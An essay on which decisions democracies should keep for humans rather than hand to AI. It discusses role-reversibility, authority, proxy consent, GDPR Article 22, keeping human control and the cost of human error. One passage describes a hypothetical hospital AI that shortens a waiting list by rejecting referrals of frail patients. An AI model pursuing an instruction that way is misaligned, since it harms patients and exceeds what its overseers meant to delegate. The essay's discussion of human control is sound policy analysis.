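In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment, a requirement they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and could one day be tried by other jurors, whereas an AI has no liberty to lose. Role-reversibility, they say, encourages jurors to think that they could have been the defendant, and it makes a verdict something that citizens impose on themselves. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants.

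The argument is meant to hold however much AI improves, so it is a stable criterion. But human courts don't meet it very well. An American immigration judge can order a deportation but, as a citizen, can't be deported. Most American states keep at least some people with serious convictions off juries, which excludes many of those who know what it is like to be a defendant. A state could fix the jury problem by changing its rules. The problem with immigration judges is harder to fix, and few people think it makes every deportation order illegitimate.

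In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might serve those ends in another way. If the purpose is to stop people from imposing harsh rules that will never affect them, AI judges could serve it too, because the legislators who chose the AI's rules would have to live under them. A senator caught shoplifting, for example, would face the same AI judge as everyone else.

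That works for whatever the legislators settled in advance, but less well for discretion. If a man stole to pay for his daughter's medicine, someone has to decide whether to be lenient, and the legislators may never have considered such a case. In a follow-up paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) make mercy central to their argument. They hold that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs it, and that nobody could automate it even in principle.

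An AI could give shorter sentences, perhaps in exactly the cases where a merciful judge would. So the argument for reserving mercy to humans must be that leniency is mercy only when it comes from someone who might have needed it too. That is a plausible account of what mercy means, though a defendant would probably accept a shorter sentence from either. Humans can also show mercy without reaching the verdict themselves. A governor can pardon someone whom an AI has convicted, and a judge could have the power to reduce a sentence that an AI has calculated.

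Equal standing matters most when a community condemns one of its members, so it would be a reason to reserve criminal verdicts and sentences for humans, and perhaps decisions to take children from their parents. It wouldn't be a reason to reserve the reading of scans, because a radiologist who finds a tumour isn't passing judgment on the patient. The case of a hospital committee that refuses a liver to a man who still drinks is less clear, because the committee may be predicting that the transplant would fail or judging that he doesn't deserve it.

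### A right to a well-calibrated machine

The law professor Aziz Huq opposes a general right to have a person decide. His paper *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing help because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody discovered the error until one conscientious official looked into the result. Huq thinks the story is misleading because it leaves out the other people who would appeal. Most readers will conclude from it that everyone in Taylor's position should be able to reach such an official.

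In an invented example, an AI refuses housing help to 1,000 people and is wrong about 50 of them. Appeals come from 20 of those 50 and from 200 of the 950 people it correctly refused. The official corrects 16 of the mistakes but also reverses 30 of the correct refusals, so the appeals raise the number of errors from 50 to 64. Huq expects wealth and education to predict who appeals better than the merits of the case do. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of well-off parents who challenge low grades that their children deserved.

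The example counts a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant as equally bad. Someone who thinks it much worse to leave Taylor homeless could still favour the appeals. Huq answers that wrongful grants have victims too, since the help could have gone to a family that needed it.

He also cites evidence from American sentencing. Federal judges had to follow guidelines that worked much like a simple algorithm until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. When probation officers overruled a risk-assessment tool, they made its predictions less accurate.

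Huq would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The machine would have to avoid flawed training data, meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and respect due process, privacy and equality. Taylor could then have demanded a better background check for everyone, including people who never appeal. This would probably help more people than an appeal to an official would.

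Huq's evidence is mostly about errors, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument doesn't depend on errors. The two sides also disagree less about which decisions to reserve than their articles' titles suggest. Huq would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical element, including much of what happens at a trial, because he thinks machines can't make them well now or in the foreseeable future. That reason would lapse if machines learned to make such decisions well, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument from role-reversibility would still apply.

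Solove and Matsumi (2024) raise a different difficulty for Huq. They argue that automated systems rely too heavily on quantifiable information and so change the nature of the decision. An official may consider whether a family is in need, while the software checks whether the family's income is below a fixed line. Even if the software is right about income 99% of the time, that doesn't show that it judges need better than the official does. This is a good warning about comparisons of accuracy, but it is weaker against current models, which can read both a family's letter and its payslips.

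### Whether being right gives anyone authority

The account of authority in legal philosopher Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) seems to favour a superior AI. People have reasons to act whether or not anyone gives them orders. Drivers, for example, have reason not to kill pedestrians. If drivers would follow those reasons better by obeying a speed limit than by judging a safe speed for themselves, the limit has authority over them, and they should obey it instead of reconsidering their speed on every road. The argument does not require a human to set the limit.

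In Raz's account, whether an authority's rules bind someone depends on that person as well as on the authority. If a leading pharmacologist knows more about a drug than the officials who regulate it, their safety rules may have no authority over her, though they bind everyone else. She would lose that exemption if the rules came from an AI that knew more than every pharmacologist.

But Raz added the condition that deciding correctly must matter more than deciding for oneself. A father may be a better judge of character than his adult daughter and still have no authority over her choice of friends. By the same reasoning, an AI with better judgment than hers could have authority over the dose of her medicine but not over whom she marries.

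This condition protects individuals better than it protects electorates. A voter decides almost nothing alone, so an AI that set taxes would hardly interfere with anybody's private choices. David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) offers a more direct objection to rule by experts: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A neighbour who knows all about nutrition can advise you to stop eating biscuits but can't order you to. Moor's *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) separates the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many Americans may be able to make a president's decisions, Moor notes, but an election gives only one of them the power.

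Estlund thinks that rulers need a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that no claim to superior wisdom will pass this test, because people reasonably disagree about who is wise. They would disagree about the wisdom of AI systems too. Economists could probably agree on which system best predicts the revenue from a tax, but they would not agree on which one best decides how much the rich should pay, because they disagree about the right amount.

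Expertise does sometimes seem to give people a right to command. In one of Estlund's own examples, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and orders a passenger to help the injured. The passenger would be wrong to refuse, and Estlund holds that a wrongful refusal doesn't release him from the duty to obey. An AI directing the evacuation of a burning hospital might have the same authority over the people inside, who all want to get out and have no time to debate the route.

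Voters also live under central banks and drug regulators whose individual decisions they never approve. Elected legislatures gave these bodies their powers and aims, and can take the powers away. An AI could hold power on similar terms. Estlund's point is therefore a reason to let only people and their representatives grant power, but not a reason for them to make the thousands of decisions that follow. People would still have chosen the aim if a legislature let an AI set interest rates to keep inflation at 2%, but not if it let the AI choose the inflation target too.

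### Acts that only one person can perform

England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs decisions for adults who can't make their own. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient in the patient's best interests, and a court may even make a will for someone who no longer understands what a will is. But under the Act, nobody may consent to marriage or sex, or vote, on another person's behalf, even if that person can't make the choice.

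The couple's agreement is part of what makes a marriage. A mother might pick an excellent husband for her daughter, but that would not mean the daughter had agreed to marry him. Montana lets a stand-in speak the vows for a soldier serving abroad, but the stand-in only delivers a choice that the soldier has made, much as a British proxy casts a ballot for a voter.

A useful test is to ask whether an act would still be the same act if someone else performed it better. If an AI reads a scan, the scan has still been read, but an apology that an AI composes and sends without the offender's knowledge isn't the offender's apology, however well written it is. The trustees' choice between the two children falls between these cases, because the mother who chose the trustees wanted their judgment but could have allowed them to delegate it.

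When a patient is able to decide, consent to treatment is like marriage and voting, because the choice is the patient's even if someone else would choose better. The Act lets such a patient reject good advice, since an unwise choice doesn't by itself show that someone lacks capacity. When the patient can't decide, it matters partly how accurately others can predict what the patient would want. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies and found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time. An AI that had learned from the patient's own writings might do better. If it did, the family should at least listen to it, though its prediction still wouldn't be consent.

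People can perform these acts without deciding much themselves. Before the 2021 German election, voters used the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire that compares their opinions with the parties' positions, more than 20 million times. Most of them presumably treated the result as information. If they all simply followed an AI's voting advice, each vote would still formally be the voter's own, but whoever tuned the AI would have most of the power. The law can't easily prevent this, because a secret ballot stops anyone from checking how a voter reached a decision. The state can ensure that nobody else marks a voter's ballot and that sources of advice are varied and honest, but it can't ensure that voters think for themselves.

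### Keeping control of what AI decides

Moor treated computers as instruments. He would let them make almost any decision they made well, but held that they should never decide what people's basic goals and values are, or which of them come first. People use those goals to judge every other decision, and they have no further standard for judging the goals themselves.

Human control over basic goals has an unusually stable justification. No test could prove that an AI is better at choosing these goals, because the test would already have to assume some goals. People may still take an AI's advice about their values, as they take a friend's.

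Moor thought this rule would leave computers plenty to do, since people rarely change their basic goals. A later commentary, *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that the rule is impossible to follow because values are intertwined with computers' decisions. For example, the kidney system's threshold already sets a priority between avoiding waste and being fair to the people in the queue. Choices like this are common, and managers may never notice many of them. The commentary seems right that nobody will find them all, but a transplant authority can still look for the important ones and make them openly.

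AI researchers who had met at Asilomar in California published a set of principles in 2017. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) discusses one that reads, in part, "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, liked its spirit but told Conn that it wasn't clear what would violate it, because people build every AI system and so in some sense delegate everything it does. People don't mind if a walking robot decides where to put its feet. Greene worried more about open-ended instructions, which leave out assumptions that any employee would understand. If a hospital tells an AI to shorten its waiting list and the AI starts rejecting referrals of frail patients, the managers have chosen to delegate the list but not to turn those patients away.

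Moor did not think a human must always be able to overrule the machine, though many people would add that requirement. He imagined computers that drive far more safely than people, and passengers who cause accidents whenever they take over. In that case, he thought, it would be better to stop them from taking over. His example is convincing about passengers, but it doesn't settle who may withdraw the cars. A transport minister who reads the accident figures can suspend the system even if no passenger can take over a car. Control over delegation therefore requires only the power to take back a whole class of decisions, which people can keep without being able to interfere in each one.

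A right to take decisions back from AI is worth little if nobody can use it. A hospital that has dismissed its radiologists can't return to human readings next month, even if its contract allows it. Utah's twelve-month agreement with Doctronic helps modestly, because officials have to decide whether to renew it rather than letting it continue by default.

The same idea now appears in international politics. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The first of his four guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit. None specifies which decisions a person must make.

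Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. He quotes the letter in a transcript published in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute wrote that AI companies are already using AI to build their next models, and that it is highly uncertain whether AI could eventually do this with no human involvement. It also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

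This is a serious objection to relying on control, because people can have an excellent reason to keep a power and still lose it, but it doesn't weaken that reason. If developers can't show that they could stop or correct a system, a government that cares about control should hesitate to delegate important decisions to it, even if its results so far have been better than people's.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A general who chooses a war's aims and a pilot who approves icons that an AI has already labelled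 could both count as "involved", but only the general clearly has control.

Huq suggests another reason for keeping people in military decisions. Fully automated drones would make each attack cheaper, so a government might attack more often. Requiring a person to be involved would slow it down, which could be worthwhile even if the drones chose targets more accurately than pilots do. This reason depends on the number of attacks, though, so a legislature that wanted fewer could also limit them directly.

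### What the law now protects

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

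Article 22 lets people consent to automation, so it treats the protection as belonging to the individual. That fits the idea of control over one's own affairs better than it fits role-reversibility, which is meant to serve the whole community. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* criticises the law for not explaining how to judge the quality of the human review. In 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so the lender can't avoid the rule just by having an employee give the final approval.

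Britain has since loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows significant automated decisions, provided the organisation tells people about them and lets them contest the result and obtain human intervention. It defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, including health data, so a British hospital that let an AI send patients home on its own might need the patients' explicit consent or a specific legal basis. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22, which would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

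Rules about courts are closer to the arguments from equal standing and authority. The preamble to the EU's AI Act says that AI may support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The preamble guides interpretation but isn't binding, while the Act's binding text classes AI that helps courts apply the law to the facts as high-risk, which brings duties including human oversight. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *State v Loomis* (2016) that a judge may not treat a risk score as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community. The ruling keeps a person in the decision, but it would be hard to detect a judge who privately always followed the score.

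### What a human decision costs

If a human errs at rate *h*, an AI errs at rate *a*, and each error costs *L*, then reserving the decision to the human costs

*L*(*h* − *a*)

per decision, plus whatever extra the human charges. An outcome-independent reason doesn't make this cost disappear, and the people who pay it may not be the ones who wanted a human. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Huq reports that the human choices that replaced it had a far lower success rate. None of the four reasons seems to justify this. A decision about where to dig doesn't condemn anyone, and the city could have kept control of the programme while letting the tool choose the holes.

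In the following invented example, the error rates for scans are the ones used earlier.

| | Reading a scan | Deciding a criminal trial |
|---|---|---|
| Human error rate, *h* | 1% | 5% |
| AI error rate, *a* | 0.5% | 3% |
| Cost of an error, *L* | £100,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Cost of reserving, *L*(*h* − *a*) | £500 | £20,000 |
| Cost if the AI never erred, *Lh* | £1,000 | £50,000 |

Having a human decide a verdict costs 40 times as much as having a human read a scan, but the case for paying is much stronger. Equal standing among its members gives a community some reason to try them itself, but it gives a hospital no reason to have radiologists rather than AI read its scans. If the hospital handles 50,000 scans a year, using radiologists would mean 250 more missed tumours, at a cost of £25 million.

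As the last row shows, a better AI makes the human decision more expensive, but with *h* and *L* fixed, that cost can never exceed *Lh*. A country that would pay £30,000 per trial for role-reversibility should give up human verdicts once the AI's error rate falls below 2%, because keeping them then costs more than £30,000. If it would pay £60,000, it should never give them up on grounds of accuracy, since even a perfect AI would save only £50,000. A better AI can therefore outweigh an outcome-independent reason only if that reason is worth less than *Lh*.

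No one knows what role-reversibility is worth in pounds, and many people will find the question offensive. But a country that refuses to answer it is still choosing how many wrong verdicts to accept. In the example, 200 human trials a year produce four more wrong verdicts than the AI would. Some of those verdicts will send innocent people to prison, and an innocent defendant might well prefer the AI.

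Whether defendants should have that option depends on whom role-reversibility serves. If it protects the defendant, the defendant should be able to waive it, and only those who wanted a human verdict would bear its risks. But one defendant can't waive it if it expresses the community's self-rule. American federal law leans towards the second view of juries, since a defendant who wants a judge to decide alone needs the agreement of the prosecution and the court. In small matters, countries already let people choose convenience over a hearing. A British driver caught by a speed camera can usually accept a fixed penalty without seeing a judge, but may insist on going to court.

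It is harder to apply the formula to marriage and voting, because they have no *h* to put into it. A voter may regret a vote, but that isn't an error that an AI could have avoided by voting instead. For the same reason, a patient's right to decide whether to consent to treatment is almost absolute. English law allows doctors to treat some detained psychiatric patients who are able to refuse and do refuse, but even then the doctors override the refusal and don't claim to consent in the patient's name.

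The choice of *L* also stays with people however small *a* becomes, because nobody can weigh the errors until someone has decided how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. The power to take decisions back, by contrast, costs money to maintain, and people can choose how much of it to pay for. The hospital might keep enough radiologists to read its urgent scans for a month if the AI failed, but decide that keeping enough to read every scan would cost too much.
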